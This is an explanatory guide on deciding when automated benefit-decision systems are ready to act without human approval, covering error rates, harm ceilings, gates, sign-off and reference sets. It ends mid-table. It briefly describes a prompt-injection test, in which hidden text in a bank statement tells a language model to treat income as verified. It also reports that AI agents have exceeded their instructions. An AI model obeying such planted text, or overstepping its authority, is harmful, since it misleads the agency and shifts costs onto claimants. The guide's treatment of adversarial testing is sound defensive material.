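# When an automated system is ready to be given decisions: audits, adversarial testing, monitoring and fallback

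## What delegating a decision to an automated system involves

An automated decision system is software that decides a case, or makes the assessment that settles it, together with the rules, data and interfaces the software depends on. Banks use such systems to approve loans, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to renew, cut or stop benefits. Some apply a few fixed rules written by a programmer. Others use machine learning to derive rules from past cases, and newer ones use a large language model to read a claimant's letters and payslips. Delegation means letting the system's output take effect without a person approving that case first.

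"Delegating" has a looser meaning here than in law. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the Gradient Institute in Australia, points out that an algorithm is not a legal subject and cannot hold legal authority. The algorithm takes over only the work of deciding. In an ordinary office, managers write the rules, and front-line staff apply them and use their discretion in cases the rules don't cover. When software replaces the front-line staff, developers have to turn the managers' aims into something precise enough for a machine, and according to the guide, all discretion towards the customer disappears. A language model changes this a little because it will produce an answer for a case that no rule covers, but no manager chose that answer and no official exercised judgement in reaching it.

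### Four degrees of automation

A hypothetical agency handles 10,000 benefit renewals a week. One claimant, who works part-time, submits her form with two payslips, one of which includes a one-off overtime payment. The software adds up the figures, finds her income above the limit and returns "refuse". An experienced caseworker would notice the overtime and renew her benefit. Whether she keeps it depends on how the agency uses the software's result.

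If the system only advises, the caseworker opens the file, sees a note that income looks too high, checks the payslips and renews the benefit. She loses only a few minutes to the system's mistake. If a person must approve each decision, the software drafts a refusal and queues it for a signature. The claimant still keeps her benefit, as long as the caseworker reads the payslips as well as the draft. If the system decides while a person watches, the refusal goes out at once, and a supervisor sees it as one line among 2,000 that day. The supervisor can reverse it, but until then the claimant goes without her money. If the system decides alone, nobody looks at the case unless she appeals.

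Delegation begins with the watched arrangement, where the output takes effect before anyone has agreed to it. To find this point in any workflow, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI programs that write software, recommends looking for the decision that turns proposed work into an outside effect, and then naming the person who owns that decision. At the agency, this point is when the payment record changes. Delegation is attractive because it reduces the time staff spend on approvals. At three minutes each, approving 10,000 renewals a week takes 500 staff hours.

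Researchers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work; the driving levels used for cars came later. For AI agents, meaning software that takes actions as well as producing text, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent turns to an approver only when it is stuck or an action is consequential, so everything else it does is already delegated. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. An agency that writes "human in the loop" in its policy has therefore said little about how much it is delegating. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) proposes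 stating whether the person only reviews, can intervene, or has final authority.

Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a much weaker one can safely run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task. Buying a better model does not by itself change the agency's arrangement. Sometimes the law fixes the arrangement. Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest impact levels, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

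### Two errors and several error rates

A yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two ways. A wrong approval grants what the agency should refuse, and a wrong refusal refuses what it should grant. The overtime case is a wrong refusal. The two fall on different people and seldom cost the same, so a single figure for "accuracy" hides a good deal. Suppose that in one week 9,000 of the 10,000 claimants are entitled to renewal and 1,000 are not, and that the system's decisions fall out like this:

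| | System approves | System refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitled | 8,910 | 90 (wrong refusals) | 9,000 |
| Not entitled | 100 (wrong approvals) | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,010 | 990 | 10,000 |

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of cases in which they could have occurred, so it depends on which cases are counted. For the same week's decisions, the rate is 1.9% over all cases (190 in 10,000), 1% among entitled claimants, 10% among those not entitled, and about 9% among refusal letters (90 in 990). Software that approved every claim would have an overall error rate of 10%.

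Michigan's automated system for unemployment insurance, MiDAS, flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that when the state re-examined some of those cases, it found the system wrong in 93% of them. A Guardian report kept in the AI Incident Database puts the number re-examined at 22,427. The 93% is the counterpart of the 9% above. Its denominator is adverse findings, so it doesn't measure errors among the claims that the system did not flag. A later review covered more than 62,000 people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. According to WKAR (2017), the state reversed about 44,000 of those cases, or 70%. The two reviews covered different sets of cases, so the lower percentage does not correct the higher one.

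The agency can only estimate its true error rate, because it rechecks a sample of the week's 10,000 cases. Suppose reviewers draw 500 cases at random and find 10 errors, a rate of 2%. Another 500 cases might have produced 6 errors, or 15. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are plausible given the sample. A 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. For 10 errors in 500, the interval runs from roughly 1% to 3.6%, or between 100 and 360 wrong decisions a week. Whoever approves the system based on the 2% estimate should also be willing to accept an error rate of 3.6%.

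### Maturity belongs to a configuration in a scope

A system is technically mature for a given scope when there is enough evidence that its errors, its weaknesses under attack and its failures stay within stated limits there. The system includes the specific version of the model, the instructions it receives, the entitlement rules, the data feeds, and the permissions that let it send a letter or stop a payment. The scope of delegation is the stated set of cases, actions and conditions within which the system may decide alone. For example, the scope could be limited to approving renewals for claimants with one employer and no change of address, whereas "benefits" is too broad to define a scope.

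In the loan system that Caetano and colleagues describe, the model only estimates the probability of repayment from a customer's transactions. The surrounding system then uses that probability, along with whatever else the bank considers relevant, to decide whether to approve the loan. Two banks could use the same model with different cut-offs and make quite different mistakes.

Data can do even more damage, because even a flawless decision rule can fail when its inputs lack information it needs. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records that the Detroit Free Press obtained point to a major fault in importing data into MiDAS, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

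A high score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks on which developers compare models, is real evidence about the model. But the test contains none of the agency's cases, runs without the agency's data feeds, and usually yields one average that doesn't separate wrong approvals from wrong refusals. Largely for this reason, *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), which merges several earlier readiness scales into one, ranks systems by the setting in which they have been shown to work rather than by reported performance. It adds two rules that also apply well here. The first is that a statement of readiness has no clear meaning until its scope is fixed, since a narrow version of a technology can be in daily use while the general version is still basic research. The second is that a system is only as ready as its least ready essential part, so if the agency joins a well-proven set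 of entitlement rules to a new document reader, the whole system is only as mature as the document reader.

Audit evidence therefore stops being valid when the system or its environment changes. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy. A change to the model, tools or environment would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it, perhaps by a quicker route for a minor update. Similarly, if a supplier replaces an agency's model overnight, the agency can't rely on the old audit because it covers a different system.

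Readiness also depends on the institution that will use the system, not only on technical maturity. In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) describe two AI tools in a large public education system that stalled even though they worked well enough technically. For one of them, which screened young children's growth from photographs, the team had collected data and begun building the model within two months. Extending the data collection to more schools took over six more months because each site needed approvals and coordination. Legara, Jose and Martinez therefore ask whether a particular institution is ready for a particular system at a particular scope, which cannot be determined from a good error rate alone.

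### What technology readiness levels leave out

Technology readiness levels are an older way for engineers to judge when something is ready. NASA developed them in 1974 to help it buy technologies at different stages of development for large space missions, according to KTN's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*. The scale has nine levels, which rate a technology by how close to real use its documented successes have come. In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, level 1 means that someone has observed and reported the basic principles, level 4 that a component works in the laboratory, level 7 that a prototype works in its operational environment, and level 9 that the finished system has flown a successful mission.

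A level reached on the engineers' scale is not permanent. Under the definitions reprinted in the National Academies' *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program*, a new engine for a reusable launch vehicle that already flies would not inherit level 9 but would start again at whatever level fits. The argument about configurations leads to the same conclusion.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) is about military systems, but most of its criticism of technology readiness levels also applies to a benefits office. The levels were developed around hardware, and they emphasize whether a component works when connected to the rest of the system. An AI component can pass that test at level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data, because one successful demonstration covers few of the situations it will meet. The levels also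 don't explicitly account for data quality, whether anyone can see why the system produced an output, or whether its users trust it too much or too little.

NASA's table has a column for software, and level 8 there includes thorough debugging and completed verification. But from level 3 to level 8, the exit criteria essentially require results to agree with predictions. Engineers can calculate what pressure a valve should hold, but nobody can calculate in advance how a learned model ought to treat an overtime payment. Bug-free software can still apply a bad rule that it learned from the data, and none of the nine exit criteria sets a maximum rate of wrong outputs. The agency's system could run for a month in the live office and meet the criteria for a high level even if one in eleven of its refusals were wrong.

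Browne and Bailey would add five criteria, each a gate with its own minimum standard. Alignment means that outputs stay within the commanders' intentions and rules. Justified confidence is trust supported by test results, including results under stress. Governance covers oversight, documentation and a way to switch the system off. Data readiness is how well the data fit the task, and human readiness is how well users understand what the system can and cannot do. Vasquez and colleagues report that case studies in related work by Browne and others found commercially mature systems, at level 9 on the old scale, that scored as low as level 1 once the assessors considered risks specific to AI. The apparent size of that gap depends on the criteria the assessors chose. Browne and Bailey's 2025 paper sets no figures for its gates and scores no actual weapon against them, and it would let a system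 through with one criterion only partly met if the need were urgent. The criteria are a good list of what to look for, but an agency still has to decide what to measure and what minimum scores to require.

### Five kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence matter most when judging whether a system is ready to decide cases, and each can expose a failure that the others would miss.

A reference set is a curated collection of cases for which human reviewers have carefully established the right decisions. Without one, an agency tends to compare the software with the agency's own past decisions, which may be wrong. If caseworkers have been misreading the overtime rule for years and the software learned from them, its decisions will match theirs almost perfectly. The agency will discover the mistake only when better-informed reviewers go back to the payslips and the regulations.

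An accuracy audit measures how often the system departs from those answers, and for whom. The people who conduct it should be independent, meaning that they neither built the system nor gain from its approval. An audit can catch a high error rate spread across ordinary cases, where no single letter looks odd to the official who sees it. In Michigan, the errors were counted only after federal officials had raised concerns, and by then the state had been issuing findings for most of two years.

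Neither of those measurements accounts for claimants who try to fool the software. In an adversarial test, people try to get the outcome they want by any means a real applicant might have. A tester might upload a bank statement with a line of near-invisible text that instructs the language model to treat all income as verified. Honest claimants do not send such documents, so the error rate on a sample of ordinary renewals can be very low even if the trick works every time.

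When the system should not decide a particular case, escalation passes it to a person. Fallback is how all cases are handled when the system is stopped or nobody can trust it. *Assured autonomy* (2025) starts from the premise that every autonomous system eventually meets conditions outside those for which it was validated, and calls for explicit rules on what it does then: allow itself fewer actions, revert to a cautious policy, or defer to people. An agency can learn whether it has enough people by rehearsing a shutdown. A trial might show that the remaining caseworkers can clear 3,000 renewals a week. If 10,000 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 7,000 every week the system is off.

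Monitoring checks whether earlier results still hold. The usual worry is drift, a change over time in the cases, the system or the relation between them that makes old measurements unreliable. It can occur without any change to the software. In 2022 Australia amended its rules for job seekers who fail to meet their obligations. AAP's *welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* explains that a human decision-maker now had to consider the person's circumstances before changing the payment. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that nobody updated the largely automated system to include this step. The system kept cancelling payments from April 2022 to July 2024, for 964 people by AAP's count, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found the cancellations unlawful. All of them could have passed an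 audit under the old law, or monitoring that compared new decisions with old reference answers, so somebody has to track changes in the law as well as the error rate.

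## Choosing which decisions to delegate and setting the pass mark

Before anyone tests the agency's system, the agency has to write down what the system may do and how many mistakes it will accept. If it waits for the test results, it will be tempted to set the pass mark just below the system's score.

The agency handles 10,000 renewals a week, and a caseworker's review costs 20 per case. An error costs 400 on average, including harm to claimants, lost money and rework. Caseworkers err in 3% of cases.

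### Writing the scope of delegation

A scope is usable if a caseworker can pick up any file and tell whether the system may decide it. The agency could begin with renewals from claimants who have one employer, an unchanged address and payslips for the whole period. It would then exclude anyone with an open appeal or a legal representative, and anyone whose disability affects how they deal with the office. "Straightforward cases" would not work as a condition, because the software would have to judge for itself which cases are straightforward. (Even inside the scope, the system can pass a single doubtful case to a person, under a threshold that the agency sets separately.)

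*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for project teams that share work with AI, suggests rating each task on how well defined its inputs and expected output are, and on how feasible it is to check the output. Adding up payslips rates high on both, but deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an interview rates low, because two experienced officials can read the same letter and disagree, and no later fact will show which was right. The agency can't measure an error rate without a way to establish the right answer, so it should not delegate such decisions.

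The scope also lists the actions the system may take, since reading a file and changing a payment record require different permissions. The agency might let the system renew a benefit at the current rate or send a refusal, but not reclaim past payments, open a fraud case or change bank details.

How easily the agency can reverse an action depends partly on the action's design. If payments stop on the day of a refusal, a claimant may miss her rent before anyone notices the mistake, and back pay a month later won't undo an eviction. If payments continue for 28 days after the refusal letter, she has time to send the missing payslip, but the agency risks losing four weeks of payments to each claimant it was right to refuse.

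The scope should include a limit on daily volume because software can repeat a mistake quickly. A caseworker who misreads the overtime rule affects only the claimants she handles, whereas software that misreads it affects every claimant with overtime pay. In the week tabulated earlier, the system refused 990 claims, or about 200 each working day. The agency could cap it at 2,000 decisions and 300 refusals a day, and send the remaining cases to people once it reaches either limit. If a broken data feed then doubled everyone's recorded income, the system would refuse at most 300 claims that day.

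Bara would also keep AI out of some work altogether, because an error would be grave or because people need the practice. The agency could reserve 500 renewals a week for caseworkers, at a cost of 10,000 in reviews, so that they keep the skills they need for appeals and shutdowns. For simplicity, the calculations below treat all 10,000 renewals as eligible for delegation.

### Where the law requires a person

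The law sometimes limits which decisions can be delegated. The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal systems into four impact levels, according to how much a decision affects people and how easily its effects can be undone. Effects at Level I are usually reversible and brief, those at Level III can be difficult to reverse and ongoing, and those at Level IV are irreversible and perpetual. A system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but at Levels III and IV the process must include specific points where people intervene, and a human must make the final decision.

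The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, dated May 2026, still ties the extent of human involvement to the impact level. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers software that only assists the officer who makes the final decision.

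Under the EU AI Act, systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits are high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. It does not itself require a person to make each final decision. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life but gives no figure for any of them, so an agency still has to choose its own pass mark.

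Neither article applies to these systems yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces the postponement to a new Article 113.

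### Whether some decisions should stay human regardless

Some also argue that people should keep making certain decisions even if the software is always right. On this view, when the state is about to take away someone's income, it owes them a hearing by a person who can understand their situation, give reasons and answer for the result. Software can print reasons, but nobody can hold it to account for them. An official might also recognise that applying a rule correctly would be cruel in a particular case, which software can't do. The argument is strongest for decisions such as taking a child into care or setting a prison sentence, which depend on judging a person and which the state backs with force.

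One reply is that two claimants with identical payslips should get the same answer, and with human reviewers the answer can depend on who reviews the file. An official with discretion to be lenient can also be harsh, and the claimant may never find out why. The Canadian directive lists more consistent decisions among its aims.

The other reply is that leaving decisions to people can delay access. Suppose the agency's caseworkers can clear only 9,000 of the 10,000 renewals that arrive each week. After six months, 26,000 people are waiting, which is nearly three weeks' work. Someone who gets a human decision three weeks after the rent was due has already been harmed by the delay.

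Neither reply answers the objection. A system can apply a bad rule consistently, and an agency can shorten a queue by hiring. But a human signature doesn't guarantee a hearing either. Legara and colleagues list human review in name only among the ways deployments fail, and Bara warns that AI output gets less scrutiny because it looks polished. An official who signs 400 drafted refusals in an eight-hour day spends 72 seconds on each, so the claimants have not had a hearing in any useful sense.

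For benefit renewals, the objection applies mainly to refusals, since few people need a hearing before their claim is approved. An agency that takes the objection seriously could let the system approve claims and send every proposed refusal to a caseworker with time to read the file. On the earlier figures, that means 990 reviews a week at a cost of 19,800, about a tenth of the cost of reviewing every claim. This is a good arrangement, and most agencies should probably start with it. The pass mark below is for the harder case, in which an agency wants the system to send refusals too, with the 28-day delay and a person available on request.

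### The break-even error rate

When people decide, the average cost of a case is the review cost *r* plus the human error rate *h* multiplied by the cost of an error *c*. When the system decides alone, the review cost disappears, leaving the system's error rate *s* multiplied by *c*. Automation is cheaper when

*s* × *c* < *r* + *h* × *c*

or, after dividing both sides by *c*,

*s* < *h* + *r*/*c*

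For the agency, the break-even point is 3% + 20/400 = 3% + 5% = 8%. This leaves out the software's running costs, which at 2 per case would lower the break-even point to 7.5%.

| Who decides | Weekly review cost | Errors per week | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, 3% errors | 200,000 | 300 | 120,000 | 320,000 |
| System, 8% errors | 0 | 800 | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| System, 2% errors | 0 | 200 | 80,000 | 80,000 |

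At an error rate of 8%, the weekly total is the same as before, but the 200,000 once spent on reviews is now the cost of 500 additional errors. The agency saves on staff, while claimants bear much of the cost of the errors. A system just under this break-even point would pass a test based on cost alone, despite making more than two and a half times as many mistakes as the people it replaced.

The result also depends heavily on *c*. An agency that counted only its own rework, at perhaps 100 per error, would calculate a break-even rate of 23%. Using the same average for caseworkers and the system can also mislead, because they may make different mixes of errors. Suppose a wrong refusal costs 1,000 and a wrong approval 200. If a quarter of caseworkers' errors are wrong refusals, their average error costs 400. If three-quarters of the system's errors are wrong refusals, its average error costs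 800 and the break-even rate falls to 4%.

The agency should still do this calculation, because a system that fails it isn't worth having. But the agency can't use the result as the pass mark.

### Harm ceilings

A harm ceiling is a maximum error rate that applies however much money the system saves. The agency sets an overall ceiling of 2%, or 200 errors a week. It separately caps wrong refusals at 0.5% of entitled claimants, or 45 a week when 9,000 claimants are entitled.

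The system in the earlier table made 190 errors, or 1.9%, so it would narrowly meet the overall ceiling. But 90 of those errors were wrong refusals, twice the number allowed, so it would fail. Without a separate ceiling on wrong refusals, the agency could meet its target by making fewer wrong approvals, which cost it money, and more wrong refusals, which mostly harm claimants.

No formula produces the 2% and 0.5% ceilings. The agency sets them below the caseworkers' 3% because software makes the same mistake for everybody in the same position, whereas caseworkers tend to make different ones. With no one reading the files, the software may also go on repeating its mistake for months. To allow for uncertainty in measurement, the agency applies the ceilings to the upper end of the confidence interval, so an estimate of 1.9% from a small sample does not pass.

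A strict ceiling can also harm claimants. If the system's true error rate is 2.5%, rejecting it leaves the work with caseworkers who err in 3% of cases, and claimants suffer 50 more errors a week than under the system. The agency might reasonably accept that for a few months while the supplier fixes the fault, but it should do so knowingly. It doesn't need to loosen the ceiling for financial reasons. Even at a 2% error rate, the system saves 240,000 a week on these figures, which leaves plenty to pay for audits and a properly staffed appeals desk.

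### Choosing the human comparison

"As good as a person" could mean several things. The average caseworker is the easiest standard to measure, and here it gives a pass mark of 3%. That average includes staff who are new or tired, so matching it preserves whatever is wrong with the current service.

Requiring a system to match the agency's best caseworker can leave most claimants worse off, because other caseworkers handle most of the files. The best caseworker might err in only 1% of cases. If the agency rejects a system with a 1.5% error rate for falling short of her, most claimants' files go back to colleagues who make twice as many mistakes as the system.

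It is usually fairer to compare software with the whole present process than with an individual caseworker, because delegation would replace the whole process. That process includes second checks, phone calls to employers and the time claimants spend waiting. If individual caseworkers err in 3% of cases and a second check catches a third of those mistakes before letters go out, the process errs in only 2%. Software that replaces both the caseworker and the second check has to be compared with the 2%. At the invented agency, one caseworker decides and nobody checks again, so the two figures are the same.

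All three standards depend on people doing the job reasonably well, which they may not. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a comparison, run by the company on its own product, in which 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and an automated check stopped 89%. A system can improve greatly on a baseline that weak and still make more errors than anyone should accept. An absolute limit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on human performance. The agency therefore requires the system to do no worse than the present process and to stay under the harm ceilings.

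### Gates and weighted scores

Managers will want to combine these requirements into a single score. Suppose the agency marks a system out of 100 on four tests and sets the pass mark at 80.

| Test | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 98 | 39.2 |
| Speed | 20% | 95 | 19.0 |
| Fallback rehearsal | 20% | 90 | 18.0 |
| Resistance to manipulation | 20% | 20 | 4.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 80.2 |

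The system passes, but its score of 20 in the last test means that testers obtained a payment they were not entitled to in 80% of the scenarios they attacked. If 200 of the 1,000 claimants who are not entitled to a payment learned the same trick, the system would pay about 160 of them every week.

Changing the weights only allows a different weakness to pass. With 40% on resistance to manipulation and 20% on accuracy, this system would score 64.6 and fail. But a system that resisted every attack and got half its decisions wrong would score 87 and pass, given the same marks for speed and fallback.

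Canada's impact assessment lets safeguards offset risk in a single score. According to the Government of Canada page, the questionnaire has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 safeguard questions, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, is at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. With 62 safeguard points, its score drops to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II, and a human no longer has to make the final decision, even though the system still makes the same decisions. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so not knowing about a risk can lower the risk score. However, the score only determines which requirements apply, and a department can't use a good result on one requirement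 to get out of another.

A gate avoids this because the system must meet it on its own, as with all five criteria in Browne and Bailey's military framework. The framework allows an exception for urgent need only if decision-makers know about the shortfall and adopt measures to deal with it, and a low score on some criteria, such as alignment or justified confidence, should stop deployment altogether. A benefits office that already has caseworkers doing the job can seldom claim such urgency.

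Bara's delegation matrix assigns a task to one of four tiers based on how structured it is, how easily its output can be checked, the consequence of an error, and the AI's demonstrated capability on that type of task. At Tier 1 the AI helps a person do the work, and at Tier 2 a person reviews all its output before use. Delegation in the sense used here begins at Tier 3, where people check only a sample afterwards. At Tier 4 they deal mainly with exceptions and periodic audits. A well-defined, easily checked task on which the AI has a mature record gets Tier 4 if errors would matter little, Tier 3 if they would do moderate harm, and Tier 2 if they would do serious harm. The matrix does not average the ratings, and a high-consequence task cannot go above Tier 2 however well it rates on the other three.

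Bara counts legal and financial harm as high, so a benefit refusal would stay at Tier 2, where a person would review it. Routine approvals might reach Tier 3 if the agency judged a mistaken payment to be a moderate harm. The matrix therefore leads to the same split between approvals and refusals as the argument about hearings. A system starts as "unproven" on any task it has never done, whatever its general reputation or achievements elsewhere. Bara has not tested the framework in the field and describes its thresholds as reasoned estimates, so the agency can borrow the structure but still has to justify its own numbers.

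Each gate adds another chance that a good system will fail by bad luck. If a sound system has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it passes all five only 77% of the time. The agency should therefore reserve gates for failures it could not tolerate. Here, the gates should be the two harm ceilings, the security test and the fallback rehearsal. Speed, price and convenience can instead go into a weighted score for choosing among the systems that pass.

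### Who signs, and when the approval expires

An office may be unable to run a system that has passed every technical test. Legara and colleagues therefore assess the institution on its operations, data, human oversight, funding and legal position. This means asking whether anyone has the authority to approve, pilot or reject the system, whether reviewers can overrule it, and whether there is a budget after the pilot ends. One of their two cases was a tool that analysed children's speech for signs of learning difficulties. Before wider use, internal reviewers required limits on who could see the children's risk scores, formal routes for referring a child to help, and a plan for continuing the project when leaders changed.

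They don't turn these questions into a score with thresholds, because two cases can't support universal cut-offs. Some shortfalls should block deployment, some should only narrow its scope, and others need monitoring. For example, the agency must stop deployment if it is unclear whether it may lawfully share the data. If it has trained only a few caseworkers to handle the cases the system passes back, it can still run a pilot in one office.

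A named person must also be responsible for the approval. Bara argues that when a "process" is accountable instead, nobody has enough incentive to keep the checking up to standard. Under the 2023 text of Canada's directive, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is normally responsible for meeting its requirements. The deputy head, who runs the department, must also approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board must approve a Level IV system. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the responsible official also approve a summary of how the system is fair, effective and compliant before it goes live. At the invented agency, the head of benefits should sign because she answers for wrong refusals and can order the system switched off, whereas the head of IT mainly answers for whether it runs.

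*Law at the Speed of AI* gives the head of benefits a legal reason to be careful. AI agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so an official can't claim that this kind of harm was unforeseeable just because nobody predicted the particular failure. The paper concludes that a responsible official could not authorise such an agent without measures that limit its authority and allow someone to revoke it. The argument relies on negligence law, and the paper also promotes its own technical scheme for these measures. Its practical advice, that she should not sign an approval she cannot withdraw, holds without the scheme.

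The approval should name the system version, scope and handover stage it covers, and it should have an end date. Canadian departments must review their impact assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. The government suggests more frequent reviews where volumes are high, many people are affected or conditions change quickly. Twelve months is a reasonable maximum term for the agency's approval. The approval should lapse sooner if the supplier changes the model, the agency changes a data feed or the entitlement rules change. With a condition like the last one, authority for the Australian cancellations described earlier would have ended when the amended law took effect in 2022.

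The agency also has to decide what happens if the approval expires before anyone renews it. Busy officials can easily put off renewing approval for a system that seems to work. If the software keeps running by default, the expiry date has no effect, so cases should go back to caseworkers until someone signs.

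## Building a reference set of human-reviewed decisions

The agency now has a pass mark of at most 2% errors overall and 0.5% wrong refusals among entitled claimants. To apply it, the agency needs cases for which it knows the right decision. It already has years of renewals on file, each with a caseworker's decision, and treating those decisions as correct would cost almost nothing.

### Why past decisions make a poor answer key

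If the reference set consists of decisions by caseworkers who err in 3% of cases, a system that never made a mistake would appear to have a 3% error rate and would fail, while one that repeated all their mistakes would score 100%. Real benefit files contain many errors. Fox 5 NY's *USDA* reports 10.1 billion dollars of improper payments in fiscal year 2025 in SNAP, the US food assistance programme.

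Old decisions can also reflect prejudice. If one office has always doubted the receipts of self-employed cleaners, software trained on its files will learn to reject those receipts, and a test against the same files will count the rejections as correct.

A claimant's result may also depend on who reviews the file. In the 1970s GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had ten state agencies decide the same 221 disability claims from identical files. According to GAO's *The Social Security Administration Should Provide More Management and Leadership*, all ten agreed on only 48 claims, or 22%. The strictest state approved 31% and the most generous 47%. States could also answer that a file lacked evidence, and did so for 18% to 50% of the claims. The claims were not a random sample, and the department in charge had serious reservations about how representative they were. But every state had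 the same files, so differences between claimants can't explain the spread.

*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to measure this kind of scatter without knowing the right answers. Managers at two financial firms wrote realistic case files. About 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other each put a dollar figure on two to four of the cases. They all did this on the same day, without knowing that the study concerned reliability. For each pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between the two figures by their average, so that 600 and 1,000 differ by 50%. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the average difference was 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. Staff with five or more years in the job disagreed roughly as much as everyone else.

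An audit at an insurance company gave similar results. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports a median difference of 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between adjusters settling identical claims. These percentages compare sums of money, so they don't convert into an error rate for yes-or-no decisions, but they show how badly managers can misjudge how consistent their staff are.

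### When later outcomes can decide

An organisation can sometimes wait for outcomes instead of relying on anyone's judgement. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid, and a court learns whether the defendants it released came back for trial. But the bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, and the court doesn't learn whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned. This is called the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision process that the new system is supposed to improve.

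Lakkaraju and colleagues described the selective labels problem in 2017, and Kleinberg and colleagues examined it in their 2018 work on bail. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which cites both, adds that a judge may have seen things that the record lacks. Suppose two defendants look the same on paper, and the judge releases only the one whose family came to court. If software that reads only the paper would release both, its advice will look safer than it is, because only the released man's good behaviour can be observed.

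Three papers offer partial remedies for the missing outcomes. Judges and loan officers differ in strictness, so someone one officer refused may resemble people a more lenient colleague approved. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses those differences to fill in some of the missing outcomes, but if every officer refuses a certain type of applicant, there are no lenient decisions to learn from. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) instead calculates a range within which a system's true performance could lie. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the record contains everything the experts saw. They suggest using the experts' decisions in place of the missing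 outcomes where experts are consistent, which helps only if the experts aren't consistently wrong.

Benefit renewals are easier to check than loan decisions in one respect. A lender can observe whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, but a claimant's income last month was the same whatever the agency decided. Tax records that arrive a year later can establish that income for both approved and refused claimants, as long as the agency looks up both groups. If it searches only for overpayments and leaves refusals to the appeals process, the selective labels problem returns.

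Appeals are a poor substitute for a reference set because few people make them. In 1997 GAO reported that of every 65 applicants refused US disability benefits, about 43 gave up and 22 appealed, of whom 14 won. Counting only successful appeals as errors gives an error rate of 22% among refusals. If all 43 who gave up were also entitled to benefits, the rate would be 88%, and the appeal records don't show where in that range the true rate lies. Appeal decisions can also be wrong. Government Executive's *GAO* (2004) cites a study in which appeal judges allowed 64% of disability cases, while the programme's quality reviewers would have allowed 13%.

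A later record should overrule the reviewers if it is enough to settle the legal question, shows a fact that the decision didn't influence, and can be obtained for both refused and approved claimants. Otherwise, the agency has to rely on careful reviewers. No tax record can show, for example, whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an interview. If a later record reveals that an employer's payslip was false, the agency should note that the decision was right on the evidence but wrong on the facts, because the remedy is to check payslips better.

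### Drawing the cases

SNAP, the US food assistance program, already runs such a review. Each month, states draw a random sample of participating households, interview them and re-examine their circumstances in detail (USDA, 2023). The regulation also requires a separate sample of "negative" cases, in which the state denied or ended benefits (copy at CustomsMobile). States review about 50,000 cases a year, and staff at the US agriculture department (USDA) check about half of them again.

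The agency should draw cases at random from all renewals within the scope, before anyone removes incomplete or awkward files. A supplier's selection of "typical" renewals may leave out the cases its software handles badly.

A purely random sample includes few rare cases. If 200 of the 10,000 weekly claimants changed jobs during the period, a random sample of 500 would include about 10 of them. The agency can instead review 100 of the 200, provided it weights each reviewed case by the number of cases in the weekly flow that it represents.

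| | Renewals a week | Reviewed | Each case stands for | System errors found | Estimated errors a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
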